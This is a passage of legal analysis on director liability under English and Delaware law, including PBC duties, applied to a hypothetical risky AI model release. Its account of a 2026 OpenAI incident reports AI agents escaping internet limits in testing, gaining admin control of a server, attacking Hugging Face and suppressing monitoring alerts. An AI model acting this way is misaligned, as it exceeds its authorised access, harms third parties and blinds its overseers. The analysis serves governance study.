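A richer claimant could have hired experts, but the judge's other objection, that ClientEarth had looked only at climate risk, would have been harder to meet. Shell's directors had to balance that risk against many other considerations, and the charity had not explained how they had struck the balance so badly that no reasonable director could have agreed with them. That is hard for an outsider to show, because the best evidence of how a board weighed competing considerations is in its papers and minutes, which a shareholder will not normally have seen when applying for permission.

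#### The claimant and the remedy

Trower accepted that ClientEarth sincerely thought the claim would benefit Shell. However, it held only 27 shares and was proposing to run a huge and expensive case, which he took as a clear sign that its real interest was something other than benefiting Shell. ClientEarth had not produced enough evidence to dispel that impression. In his view, if it would not have sued without its wish to advance its own policy agenda, it was not bringing the claim in good faith.

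Most of Shell's other shareholders seemed content. The board's plan won 88.4% of the votes cast in 2021, and a progress report won 80% the next year. ClientEarth had the support of investors holding about 0.17% of the shares, and others with a similar holding had written agreeing with its arguments. Resolutions from Follow This, an activist shareholder group, had won 30.47% and 20.29% of the votes, but the judge thought those investors had voted for more information, not for a lawsuit.

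ClientEarth wanted a mandatory injunction ordering the directors to adopt and carry out a climate strategy that complied with their duties. Trower thought this far too imprecise. Whenever the two sides disagreed about whether the strategy was good enough, they would have to return to court, and a judge would end up supervising the business. ClientEarth also asked for a declaration that the directors had broken their duties, but Trower could not see what purpose that would serve, since shareholders could express disapproval by voting at a general meeting.

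ClientEarth's remaining complaint was about a court order from The Hague, which had told Shell in 2021 to cut its emissions by 45% by 2030. The charity said that the directors had no plan to comply in time. Trower held that English law gives directors no separate duty to the company to make it obey a foreign court, and noted that the Dutch judges had left Shell free to choose its own method. (A Dutch appeal court set aside the 45% target in 2024.)

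### How far the ruling applies to AI

A claimant who argued that an English developer's directors must give catastrophic risk "appropriate weight" would almost certainly lose, for the reasons Trower gave. An AI safety charity with a handful of shares would also have to show that it was suing for the company's benefit and not for its own cause. The evidence of shareholder support would not help it either. At a wholly owned subsidiary such as Google DeepMind, only the parent can give shareholder approval.

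An AI claimant would have a weaker scientific case than ClientEarth had. Trower found that ClientEarth had made out a preliminary case that Shell faced material and foreseeable risks from climate change, and Shell broadly agreed, so the dispute was over Shell's response. The directors in the release case could also dispute the danger itself, and no body of measurements could settle that question in the way temperature records help to settle arguments about warming. A duty to follow the scientific consensus would mean little because there is no consensus on the danger.

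The claimant in the release case might, however, have better evidence about the company than ClientEarth had about Shell. ClientEarth had to build its case from published reports, whereas the warning in the release case comes from the developer's own safety team, whose members could testify about what they told the board. The decision is also narrower than Shell's, because the board has only a few realistic options, such as releasing the model now, testing it for longer, or offering it to a limited group of customers. An expert witness could compare these much more easily than they could assess thirty years of investment in oil, gas and wind.

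Trower's objection to the injunction might not apply either, because an order not to release a named model until a named laboratory had finished a list of tests would be precise, and it would be clear whether the company had obeyed it. But the claimant would have to learn of the release in time to ask for the order, and would still need to show that the directors were probably in breach.

That would be difficult under section 174, even with good evidence, because the test is based on the company's interests. Release is worthwhile for the shareholders even on the safety team's estimate, so it falls within the range of reasonable decisions. The claimant would have a better chance challenging how the board made the decision, for example by showing that the directors never read the report.

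### Giving up profit for safety

A director might instead worry that shareholders could sue if the board held back a profitable model. The main Delaware case is eBay v Newmark (2010), which concerned the classified advertising site craigslist.

Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster controlled craigslist, which offered most of its services free, and eBay owned 28.4% of the shares. After eBay launched a competing business, the two men adopted three measures against it, including a "poison pill", which makes building up a large stake ruinously expensive. They said the pill would protect the site's culture of public service after their deaths. The court upheld one measure and cancelled the other two, including the pill, according to the law firm Potter Anderson's summary, *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*.

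In the best-known line of his opinion, Chancellor William Chandler wrote of craigslist, Inc. that "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that," where "that" meant promoting the corporation's value for the benefit of its stockholders. He admired the two men's wish to serve the community, but said that after taking eBay's money they could not run the company in a way that openly rejected making money for shareholders.

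The decision is a smaller obstacle to caution than that remark suggests. Courts review poison pills more strictly than ordinary business decisions because directors can use them to protect their own positions. The defendants had to show that theirs was a reasonable response to a real threat, and the judge found that they had adopted it to punish eBay. He also said that, under the business judgment rule, judges will not question a rational view of how charitable gifts, higher wages or a particular culture will eventually benefit stockholders. eBay had not asked him to make craigslist charge for its advertisements. *The Corporate Objective after eBay v. Newmark* concludes that the ruling may even leave room for a company to pursue a social benefit.

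Suppose the developer in the release case is an ordinary Delaware corporation. Another six months of testing would cost it $1 billion in lost sales and cut the chance of a catastrophe from 0.5% to 0.1%. The shareholders' expected loss from a catastrophe would fall by $2 billion, so the delay would be worth it even without counting the benefit to outsiders. If the delay cost $4 billion instead, shareholders could expect to be $2 billion worse off, while outsiders could expect to be $20 billion better off.

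The directors could still lawfully choose the more expensive delay if they honestly thought it would benefit the company in other ways, such as by keeping customers' trust or avoiding a clash with regulators. A judge applying the business judgment rule would not check their calculations. They would be at legal risk if the minutes recorded that the delay was bad for shareholders, now and in the long run, and that the board had chosen it purely for the good of humanity. Inventing a commercial reason would not protect them, because a board that lies about its purpose is not acting in good faith. But most directors who worry about a catastrophe will also think it would be terrible for the company.

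OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work in August and September 2026:

- OpenAI paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until the 28th, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026).
- In September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI said that it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported this in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).
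- Later that month came news that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Reuters carried the story as *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).
- Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

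A shareholder who sued over the lost revenue would have to overcome the business judgment rule, under which Delaware judges would not ask whether a shorter pause would have been enough. There were also good commercial reasons for caution, since a model that exceeds its instructions could damage a customer's systems and bring lawsuits and official investigations.

Both developers are also PBCs, so their lawyers could also argue that directors may give weight to the public's interests for their own sake. Alphabet's or Meta's directors would have to rely on the commercial reasons.

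The business judgment rule protects haste in the same way. If a board had discussed the same incidents properly and decided in good faith to carry on training, the same presumption would have applied to its decision. Section 172 gives English directors similar freedom to choose caution or haste, provided they do not mislead their own boards, as Costa did in Saxon Woods.

### Does permission change what directors do?

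More than thirty American states go further than Delaware. They have passed constituency statutes, which let directors consider employees, customers, local communities and others when deciding whether to sell the company. Many of these statutes were a response to the hostile takeovers of the 1980s. Most scholars think directors may use them to help such groups even at the shareholders' expense, but a committee of the American Bar Association read them more narrowly.

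Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita (2021), in *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain*, examined whether directors had used this freedom. They collected 110 sales of public companies to private equity firms between 2000 and 2019, each worth at least $50 million and governed by a constituency statute in one of 17 states. They chose private equity buyers because these firms have strong reasons to cut costs, so directors who wanted to protect anyone besides shareholders had good reason to do so in these sales. Earlier research had found that employment at public companies fell by 13% in the two years after such a buyout, relative to similar companies.

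The three then read the sale agreements and the documents the companies sent to shareholders. The directors had clearly bargained, since buyers made more than one offer in 89% of the sales and the terms improved in 78%. The benefits went mostly to shareholders and the people doing the bargaining.

| Group | What it got in the 110 sales |
|---|---|
| Shareholders | An average premium of 30% over the earlier share price |
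| Top executives | A median of $13.05 million per company on their shares, and $8.05 million in other payments |
| Employees | Limits on firing in 3% of sales; temporary protection of pay and benefits for those kept on in 68%, typically for a year |
| Customers | A promise about privacy in one sale |
| Suppliers and creditors | Nothing |
| Local communities | A pledge to keep the headquarters in place in 8% of sales, and to continue local investment or giving in 4% |
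| The environment | Nothing |

The figure for limits on firing is slightly uncertain. The draft's table gives 3%, but its text reports five sales, which is closer to 5%. Agenda (2020), a news service for company directors, covered an earlier version and also reported that 95% of sales had no such limits. The discrepancy matters little because all five agreements prevented employees from enforcing the promise.

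The study had no comparison group of sales in states without such statutes. Bebchuk and colleagues argue that they did not need one because, if employees got almost nothing where directors were free to help them, the statutes cannot have done much good. That reasoning holds for the terms of completed sales. But directors who cared about employees might have refused to sell to private equity at all, and those companies would not appear in the sample. The researchers reply that such directors would more often have sold with protections attached, and that hardly any did. They assume that buyers would have accepted protections strong enough to matter, which the study cannot show.

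Their explanation is that directors' pay and prospects depend on shareholders and buyers, not on employees or towns. They found other explanations less convincing, including uncertainty about what the statutes allowed and the need for shareholders to approve the sale.

Supporters of stakeholder governance, the idea that boards should serve all the groups a company affects, have mostly attacked Bebchuk's general position rather than these figures. Lipton and Savitt (2021) do so in *More Myths from Lucian Bebchuk*. Another reply, *On the Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, admits that a more inclusive model will not solve every problem but says that doing nothing should not be an option. Bebchuk and his colleagues do not recommend doing nothing; they fear that faith in directors' goodwill will weaken the pressure for laws that protect outsiders directly.

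A company sale is also an extreme case, because many of the directors are about to leave and will not have to face the workers whom the new owner dismisses. A frontier developer's directors usually stay on after a release, and their reputations and shareholdings would suffer if it went badly. So they have more reason to be careful than the directors in the study, at least about accidents that people could trace to their company.

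The pauses of 2026 do not show that legal permission led the developers to stop, because they also had commercial reasons to do so. Better evidence would be a board that held back a model even though it expected the delay to leave shareholders worse off in the long run.

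## Bad faith and failure of oversight in Delaware law

English judges ask whether a director honestly believed that she was serving the company. Delaware judges instead presume that she acted in good faith, and a claimant has to show that she did not.

That burden matters most when the company has an exculpation clause, as nearly every large Delaware corporation does. Suppose the board in the release case approves the model after ten minutes' discussion, without opening the safety team's report. This is probably gross negligence, which the clause excuses. A claimant who wants damages must therefore argue that the directors did something worse, for example that they knew they were supposed to read the report and chose not to.

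### What counts as bad faith

Delaware's usual definition of bad faith comes from a dispute about severance pay. The Walt Disney Company hired Michael Ovitz as its president in 1995. It dismissed him 14 months later, and his contract entitled him to about $130 million in severance. Shareholders sued the directors for approving the contract without properly working out what it might cost. The directors won at trial, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2006. The judges thought the board had fallen well short of best practice but had not been grossly negligent, let alone acted in bad faith.

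The court's examples of bad faith might look like this in the release case:

- A director intends to harm the company. She has secretly bet against its shares, and votes for release because she expects the model to fail.
- A director intends the company to break the law. He knows that a statute requires an outside test before release, and votes to skip it because the fine is small.
- A director consciously disregards a duty that she knows she has. She leaves the safety report unopened so that she can say later that nobody told her.

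Deliberately acting for some purpose other than the company's interests is bad faith too, even if the purpose is a noble one.

The list includes neither gross negligence nor sincere error. A director who sincerely thinks the safety team's estimate is absurdly high is therefore as well protected in Delaware as she would be under section 172. Directors who made no decision are harder to judge, because a court has to work out whether they failed to notice a problem or deliberately ignored it.

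### Two ways to fail at oversight

The duty of oversight deals with boards that did nothing. Chancellor William Allen set it out in Caremark (1996). Employees of Caremark International, a healthcare company, had illegally paid doctors for referring patients, and the company had paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements. Shareholders said the directors should have stopped the payments to doctors.

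The two sides settled, and Allen had to decide whether the settlement was fair. The directors would pay nothing, but he approved it because the claim against them was so weak. He still said that directors must make a good-faith effort to see that the company has a system for bringing serious problems to their attention. He also warned that a claim for breach of this duty was "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law", a remark that *Duty of Oversight* (2026) quotes in an account of a recent case.

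The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach in Stone v Ritter (2006). AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its staff had failed to report suspicious transactions by two men who were running a fraud. The court held that a claimant can prove a failure of oversight by showing either that the directors completely failed to set up any reporting system or controls, or that they set up a system but consciously failed to monitor it and so ignored its warnings.

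At an AI developer, the first branch might apply if nobody had to tell the board when a model escaped from its test environment. The second might apply if the board received a monthly list of such escapes and never discussed it.

Under both branches, the claimant must show that the directors knew they were not doing their job. AmSouth's directors won because the bank had a compliance department, staff training and regular reports to the board. The system had failed to stop the fraud, but that did not show that the directors had acted in bad faith.

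The court also classified a failure of oversight as a breach of the duty of loyalty, even when the directors had nothing to gain. It reasoned that a director who knowingly neglects her duties is not being loyal to the company. An exculpation clause therefore does not protect her.

### Food, drugs and aircraft

For over a decade after Stone v Ritter, judges dismissed most oversight claims at the start of the case. At that stage a judge assumes that the claimant's detailed allegations are true and asks whether they would support a finding of bad faith. In 2019 some claims began to survive that stage.

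Marchand v Barnhill (2019) concerned Blue Bell, which made only ice cream. Its managers had received repeated reports of listeria, a dangerous bacterium, in its factories. In 2015 contaminated ice cream killed three people, and the company had to recall all its products and lay off more than a third of its workforce.

The trial judge thought Blue Bell's safety manuals and government inspections of its plants were enough, but the Delaware Supreme Court disagreed because neither involved the board. The directors had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to tell them about serious problems. The court called food safety "mission critical" for a company that sold one kind of food. It let the claim go ahead under the first branch, and the case settled for $60 million.

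Clovis Oncology had no products on sale, and its future depended on a lung cancer drug. Under the rules of the drug's clinical trial, managers could count only confirmed improvements in patients, but they also counted unconfirmed ones, which made the drug look much better than it was. Unlike Blue Bell's directors, the Clovis board received detailed reports. The shareholders alleged that these reports showed managers were breaking the trial's rules, and that the directors did nothing while the company published inflated results. In late 2019 a judge allowed the claim to proceed under the second branch, but it never reached trial.

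Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In the first Boeing case, shareholders used both branches, alleging that the board had no mechanism for overseeing safety before the first crash and ignored warnings between the two crashes, according to The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021). They also alleged that the directors treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let the claims against the directors continue but dismissed those against the officers, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*.

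In the settlement, the directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million. Boeing also agreed to create a board committee for aerospace safety, to have at least three directors with relevant expertise, and to separate the jobs of chief executive and chair.

No judge found any of these directors liable. The rulings show what a shareholder has to allege to get past the first stage, after which directors have a strong reason to settle.

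#### The second Boeing case

In January 2024 a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet. Workers had removed its bolts for a repair and not put them back. Shareholders sued 25 current and former directors and officers. Zurn was again the judge. She had by then become a justice of the state's supreme court, but sat in the lower court for this case. She dismissed the whole claim on 13 August 2026.

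Zurn (2026) described a very different board in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*. The directors discussed aircraft safety at every meeting, and the new safety committee met at least 23 times in two and a half years. The directors received regular reports on inexperienced workers, defective parts from a supplier and poor record-keeping, and on what managers were doing about each. In October 2023 they approved a $100 million investment in the supplier.

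The shareholders had searched these reports and presented dozens of passages as red flags. Zurn objected that this would turn thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty" (quoted in Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, 2026). According to the law firm Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), the ruling means that a claim based on a red flag must show that the flag clearly signalled illegality or impending damage to the company, that the directors consciously ignored it, and that it was closely related to the harm that followed.

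Zurn thought that much of the reporting had nothing to do with the missing bolts. Some of it was more relevant, since the board had heard about poor record-keeping and the workers had made no record of removing the bolts. But the board had also heard about efforts to improve the records, which made it hard to conclude that the board was consciously ignoring the problem.

One objection to the ruling is that directors can protect themselves by commissioning reports and discussing them, even if the product stays dangerous. Zurn's answer, which is partly persuasive, is that directors would prefer to receive fewer warnings if every warning that reached the board counted against them. Judges therefore assess whether directors paid attention, not whether they made the aircraft safe.

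### Business risk and illegality

Delaware judges are much more forgiving when directors take a commercial risk than when they let the company break the law. In Citigroup (2009), shareholders alleged that the bank's directors had cost it billions by ignoring signs that the American housing market was collapsing. Chancellor Chandler dismissed the oversight claim. He reasoned that banks make money by taking risks, and that a judge who punished directors for misjudging one would be second-guessing the decisions that the business judgment rule protects.

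Massey Energy was a coal company with a long record of safety violations. In 2010 an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 people. Shareholders alleged that its directors had allowed managers to treat safety law as an obstacle to profit. Vice Chancellor Leo Strine (2011) thought this claim would probably survive a motion to dismiss. He explained that directors may not knowingly cause a company to break the law, even if they sincerely believe that doing so will make its shareholders richer.

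Strine refused to stop the sale of Massey to another coal company, and the sale ended the shareholders' right to sue on Massey's behalf. The Court of Chancery dismissed what remained of the litigation in 2017. But Zurn later repeated Strine's distinction in the second Boeing case. According to Mondaq, she acknowledged that directors use their judgment in managing business risks but have no discretion to disobey "black-and-white legal obligations".

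Suppose the directors in the release case discuss the safety team's estimate and vote for release. If no law forbids the release, the judge will treat the decision as a business risk, like Citigroup's mortgages. Now suppose a statute forbids the release of any such model until an outside laboratory has tested it, and sets a fine of $10 million. The company would still profit, since the release earns $5 billion. But directors who knew about the statute and released the untested model would have acted in bad faith, even if they sincerely believed that the model was safe and that releasing it would benefit the shareholders.

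The statute makes the catastrophic risk a compliance risk, so the claimant no longer has to argue about whether 0.5% was the right estimate or show that the directors secretly agreed with it. She needs to prove that the law required the test and that the directors knew the company had not done it, and documents and witnesses can settle both points.

This works best when the legal duty is specific. If a statute required "reasonable care," directors could argue that they thought they were complying. The duty also has to cover the model in question. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents and secure their most powerful models, but The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that these duties begin only when a model goes on the market.

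Even a successful claimant might recover little, because damages cover only the company's own loss. A company that makes $5 billion by breaking the law and pays a $10 million fine may not have lost anything overall.

The closest case to AI involved SolarWinds, a software company. Hackers broke into its product and used it to reach many of its customers, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to oversee cybersecurity. In 2022 Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock accepted that cybersecurity was mission critical for such a company, but he dismissed the claim because the directors had not knowingly let SolarWinds break the law and their weak supervision was not bad faith.

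Glasscock left open the possibility of liability for a business risk in some "extreme hypothetical". The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* suggests that AI could be such a case because of how much damage it might do. That seems optimistic, because a larger disaster would not by itself show that directors had acted in bad faith, and the size of the damage was not why the SolarWinds claimants lost.

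### Officers

Officers, such as the chief executive or the head of security, usually know more about a dangerous model than outside directors do. In January 2023 Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight. The case concerned the former head of human resources at McDonald's, whom shareholders accused of ignoring widespread sexual harassment and of harassing staff himself. Laster held that officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information about their own areas and report serious problems upwards. In March he dismissed the claims against the company's directors, who had taken steps to deal with the problem.

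Matera's *Algorithmic Oversight* applies this to companies that rely on AI to detect misconduct and other risks. It argues that the executives in charge of such systems must pass credible warnings to the board. By the same reasoning, a shareholder could argue that the chief executive in the release case, who hid the power-grid test from his board, knowingly failed to report a red flag in his own area.

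Officers are also more exposed than directors to claims of carelessness. Since 2022 Delaware corporations have been able to extend exculpation clauses to senior officers, but not for claims brought on the company's behalf. A shareholder bringing a derivative claim can therefore seek damages from an officer for gross negligence. But if most of the directors do not face liability themselves, they can normally decide that the company should not sue an officer such as its head of security.

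### The Hugging Face incident

*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) said on 14 May that no Delaware court had yet decided an oversight claim about AI. In June, *Operational AI Washing*, a Law360 article by lawyers at Akerman, said there was still no final decision. There appears to have been no such ruling by late November. But in July an incident at OpenAI provided the sort of facts on which a shareholder might base a claim.

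OpenAI had been testing how good its models were at cyberattacks, in an environment it meant to isolate from the internet. The models were working as agents, carrying out tasks by themselves with software tools. About 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says the agents were trying to solve the test's problems and that no employee intended the attack. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

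There had been signs of trouble for two months. These are the main dates in OpenAI's technical report of August 2026:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8–13 May | One agent tried and failed to get around limits on its internet access. Others began leaving messages for each other on a shared server |
| By 26 May | Agents had reached the internet without permission. Around this time an internal team noticed some of the messages and the unauthorised access |
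| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, but those on call advised that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by the agents made the server unavailable. Staff found that they had gained administrator-level control of it, and took it offline |
| 7 July | After making repairs, OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations |
| 8–13 July | Agents found another way to the internet, then broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
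| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident |
| 19–21 July | Another alert led OpenAI to investigate. It stopped the evaluation, realised that its agents were probably responsible and told the public |

OpenAI has said that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also said that in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not grasped the significance of the agents' messages to each other.

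Much less is public about what the directors knew. The OpenAI Foundation has a Safety and Security Committee, which also oversees safety at the business. Not For Private Gain (2026) could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes, or whether it had any part in the decisions that led to the attack. The coalition is critical of OpenAI, and some of its authors work for a group that later sued the company, but OpenAI does not appear to have published anything that answers either question. OpenAI says that staff reported regularly to executive leadership during the response to the July alert. Sam Altman is both chief executive and a director, so at least one director probably knew by then, though the attack had already ended.

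An outside review did not settle the matter either. OpenAI commissioned two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to do it but asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The weeks before 7 July are more important to a shareholder, because a board that knew about the problem could still have stopped the tests then.

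#### The lawsuits so far

The lawsuits after the incident were against OpenAI, not its directors. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the campaign group whose staff helped write the Not For Private Gain update, sued under California's anti-hacking and unfair-competition laws (Business Today, *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. In his complaint, he says that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Only 27 of these incidents were public, according to Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* (2026), which cites NBC News. OpenAI said in a statement to the Associated Press that the lawsuit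 seemed to single it out over a problem that every major AI developer had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

California Attorney General Bonta's case against OpenAI rests on unfair competition and public nuisance. He has to show that the company's conduct was unlawful, but does not have to prove that any particular director acted in bad faith. The case is not an oversight claim, though it sounds like one when he writes in a newsletter that OpenAI "disregarded red flags" (quoted in The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

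### Could a shareholder win?

Suppose a shareholder of OpenAI Group brings an oversight claim over the attack, and the company's charter has the usual exculpation clause. She would have to make her case in the complaint, using company records obtained beforehand, because she could not yet question witnesses or demand documents through the lawsuit. Today's General Counsel's *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit* (2025) describes Zurn applying that restriction in the second Boeing case.

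Her best evidence would be the close match between the warnings and the harm. Boeing's shareholders relied on reports about many different manufacturing problems. At OpenAI, the May, June and early July warnings all involved agents misusing the kind of server they later used to reach Hugging Face. Few people would deny that a frontier developer's control of its models is mission critical.

Under the second branch she would need to prove that these warnings reached the directors. An on-call engineer's knowledge does not automatically count as theirs. If the minutes showed that the board had heard about the June alert and asked no questions, she would have the beginnings of a case. The directors would answer that staff had taken the server offline in July, repaired it and blocked the routes the agents had used. Those repairs were inadequate, but a director who believed they were adequate would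 not have consciously ignored the danger.

If the warnings never reached the board, the shareholder would lose on the second branch but have a better argument on the first. She could compare OpenAI with Blue Bell, where managers knew about the listeria and the directors had no reliable way to find out. The directors' obvious reply would be to point to the Safety and Security Committee. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in another case that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, and Not For Private Gain accepts this as evidence that the committee has used its powers.

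The shareholder might respond that reviewing models before release is different from hearing about escapes during internal tests, and that the committee belongs to the Foundation's board, not OpenAI Group's. These are reasonable points, and records showing that nobody had to report escapes to either board would strengthen them. But the first branch requires a complete failure to set up a system, and a judge could easily decide that OpenAI had an incomplete one, which is the basis on which AmSouth's directors won.

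Even if a court found that OpenAI had violated California's anti-hacking law, the shareholder would still need to show, under Massey, that the directors knowingly allowed the violation. An unauthorised attack that the company failed to notice for a week is poor evidence of a plan to profit from crime. She would have a stronger claim if the directors had learned in June that agents were getting into other companies' systems and had let the tests continue.

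She would also have to show that the company lost money. California is asking for up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe up to $200,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. If it counted each customer who saw a misleading safety statement as a violation, the total could be very large. Legal fees and the cost of the investigation would add to the loss in either case.

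This claim would probably fail on the public evidence. A claim about a later attack might be stronger, because OpenAI's directors can no longer say they did not know their models could break out and attack another company. Boeing's directors were in a similar position between the two crashes.

The directors have had further warnings since. OpenAI reported in early October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, according to Bonta's complaint as described by the Associated Press. Matera argues that signs of a failing monitoring system can themselves be red flags, because they give directors who rely on the system reason to doubt its reports. If the board heard about the suppressed alerts and kept trusting the same monitors, a shareholder could cite that against the directors after another attack. Their best defence would be the training pauses of August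 and September and the new safeguards, if the minutes recorded the board's part in those decisions. Under the 2026 Boeing ruling, that defence could be enough even if the safeguards had failed.

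## The balancing duty of public benefit corporations

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are public benefit corporations (PBCs), so their directors have a duty that Alphabet's and Meta's do not. Delaware created the PBC in 2013 and made converting to one easier in 2020 by no longer requiring a supermajority shareholder vote, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). Section 365(a) of the Delaware General Corporation Law requires PBC directors to look after more people than ordinary directors must, but subsections (b) and (c) make it very hard to hold them liable for failing to do so.

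### Section 365, clause by clause

Under subsection (a) of Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2024), the board "shall" run the company in a way that balances shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* uses milder language, saying that Delaware law "expressly permits" directors to balance these interests and that this gives Anthropic's board "legal latitude". The word "shall" makes balancing compulsory, but "latitude" is still a fair description because the legislature attached no weights to the interests, so a director who has considered all three can decide how much each one counts.

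PBC law still gives outsiders more weight than section 172 of the Companies Act does. An English director considers the community while pursuing the company's success, whereas a PBC director can treat the community's safety as an end in itself and accept lower profits to protect it.

Under subsection (b), directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or because the company's conduct affects them. If a model might help someone attack a city's power grid, the directors must weigh the residents' interests, but the residents cannot sue if the directors fail to do so.

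Under the safe harbour in the rest of subsection (b), a director has satisfied her duties to the company and its shareholders if her decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The last condition is generous, since it is met by any decision that at least one sensible person might have approved. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, call the safe harbour a "statutory business judgment rule".

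The safe harbour for directors of public benefit corporations does not mention good faith, unlike the ordinary business judgment rule. Read literally, it would protect an informed director with no conflict of interest, whatever she believed. Judges would probably read a good-faith requirement into it. Leo Strine, the judge in the Massey case, assumed one in a 2014 article, where he described the safe harbour as protecting a board's "good faith balancing".

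Subsection (c) first provides that owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest when she balances interests, unless it would also do so at an ordinary company. Without this rule, almost every founder would have a conflict, because founders gain whenever the board favours shareholders.

Under subsection (c), if a director has no conflict of interest, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for the purposes of the exculpation clause or indemnification (the company's power to pay its directors' legal costs and liabilities). The exculpation clause therefore still frees the director from damages. Before 2020 a PBC had to write this protection into its charter, but now it applies automatically unless the charter removes it.

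In the release case, the three subsections would affect possible claims like this:

| Claim | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A city resident sues because the board ignored the danger to her | Fails under (b), because directors owe her no duty |
| A shareholder says the board gave the danger too little weight | Fails under (b) if the directors were informed and had no conflict |
| A shareholder seeks damages because the board never opened the safety report | Fails under (c) if the charter has an exculpation clause |
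| A shareholder asks for an order stopping the release because the board never opened the report | Might succeed, because exculpation clauses cover only damages |

The last two claimants would also need the minimum shareholding that section 367 sets for claims to enforce the balancing duty.

A duty to balance three goals is also harder for a director to breach, because a board can cite the public's interest to justify giving up $4 billion of profit for safety, or its shareholders' interest to justify taking a risk for $5 billion.

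### Revlon and the duty to get the best price

The first written decision on PBC directors' duties arose from a sale of control, the situation in which directors of ordinary corporations have the least freedom. The rule for such sales comes from Revlon v MacAndrews & Forbes (1986). Revlon, a cosmetics company, was resisting a hostile bid from Ronald Perelman. Its board favoured a rival bidder, partly because that bidder promised to support the price of Revlon's notes, whose holders were threatening to sue the directors.

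In Revlon, the Delaware Supreme Court held that once a sale was inevitable, directors had to get the best price for shareholders and could not accept less to help noteholders. Strine pointed out in his article that, under this rule, a board choosing between bidders cannot ask which would treat employees, communities or the environment best. A board that has to balance those interests against price cannot follow the same rule.

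### Drakes Landing v Tilden Park

MPower Financing, a Delaware PBC, lends to international students to study in North America. It seemed to be nearing profitability in late 2024, but its loan agreements required it to hold at least $17 million in cash by 31 January 2025, and an attempt to raise money from investors had failed. Two investment firms, Tilden Park and King Street, offered to help. They already held nearly $109 million of MPower's debt and 25.5% of its shares, and Tilden Park had chosen two of its directors.

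The two firms first offered $15 million. The day before the deadline, they raised this to $20 million and asked for the right to convert the debt they already held into shares at $2.04 each, a price they later increased to $2.25. MPower's last funding round, in 2021, had valued the shares at $15.50. Conversion would give the two firms nearly 85% of the company and reduce everyone else's combined holding from 74.5% to about 15%.

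The board approved the outline of the deal, with Tilden Park's two directors standing aside, and appointed a special committee of three independent directors to examine it. The committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, and gave other investors from 6 to 15 March to propose a better deal. MPower's chief executive and one of its lawyers recommended a shareholder vote, and holders of more than half the shares objected to the deal and asked for one. The committee approved the deal on 28 March without a vote. The final terms also let the two firms choose seven directors, a majority of the board.

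Investors with nearly 30% of the shares sued the committee's members for breach of duty and the two firms for helping in the breach. They mainly complained that the adviser had not searched hard enough for a deal that would dilute them less.

In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026), Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed both claims on 29 July. Nobody disputed that the deal transferred control, or that Revlon would have applied to an ordinary company. Cook explained that earlier judges had used Revlon both as a standard of conduct (get the best price) and as a standard of review (how closely a court examines what the board did). He held that the standard of conduct cannot apply to a PBC, because the legislature has told its directors to balance three interests and they cannot do that while pursuing price alone.

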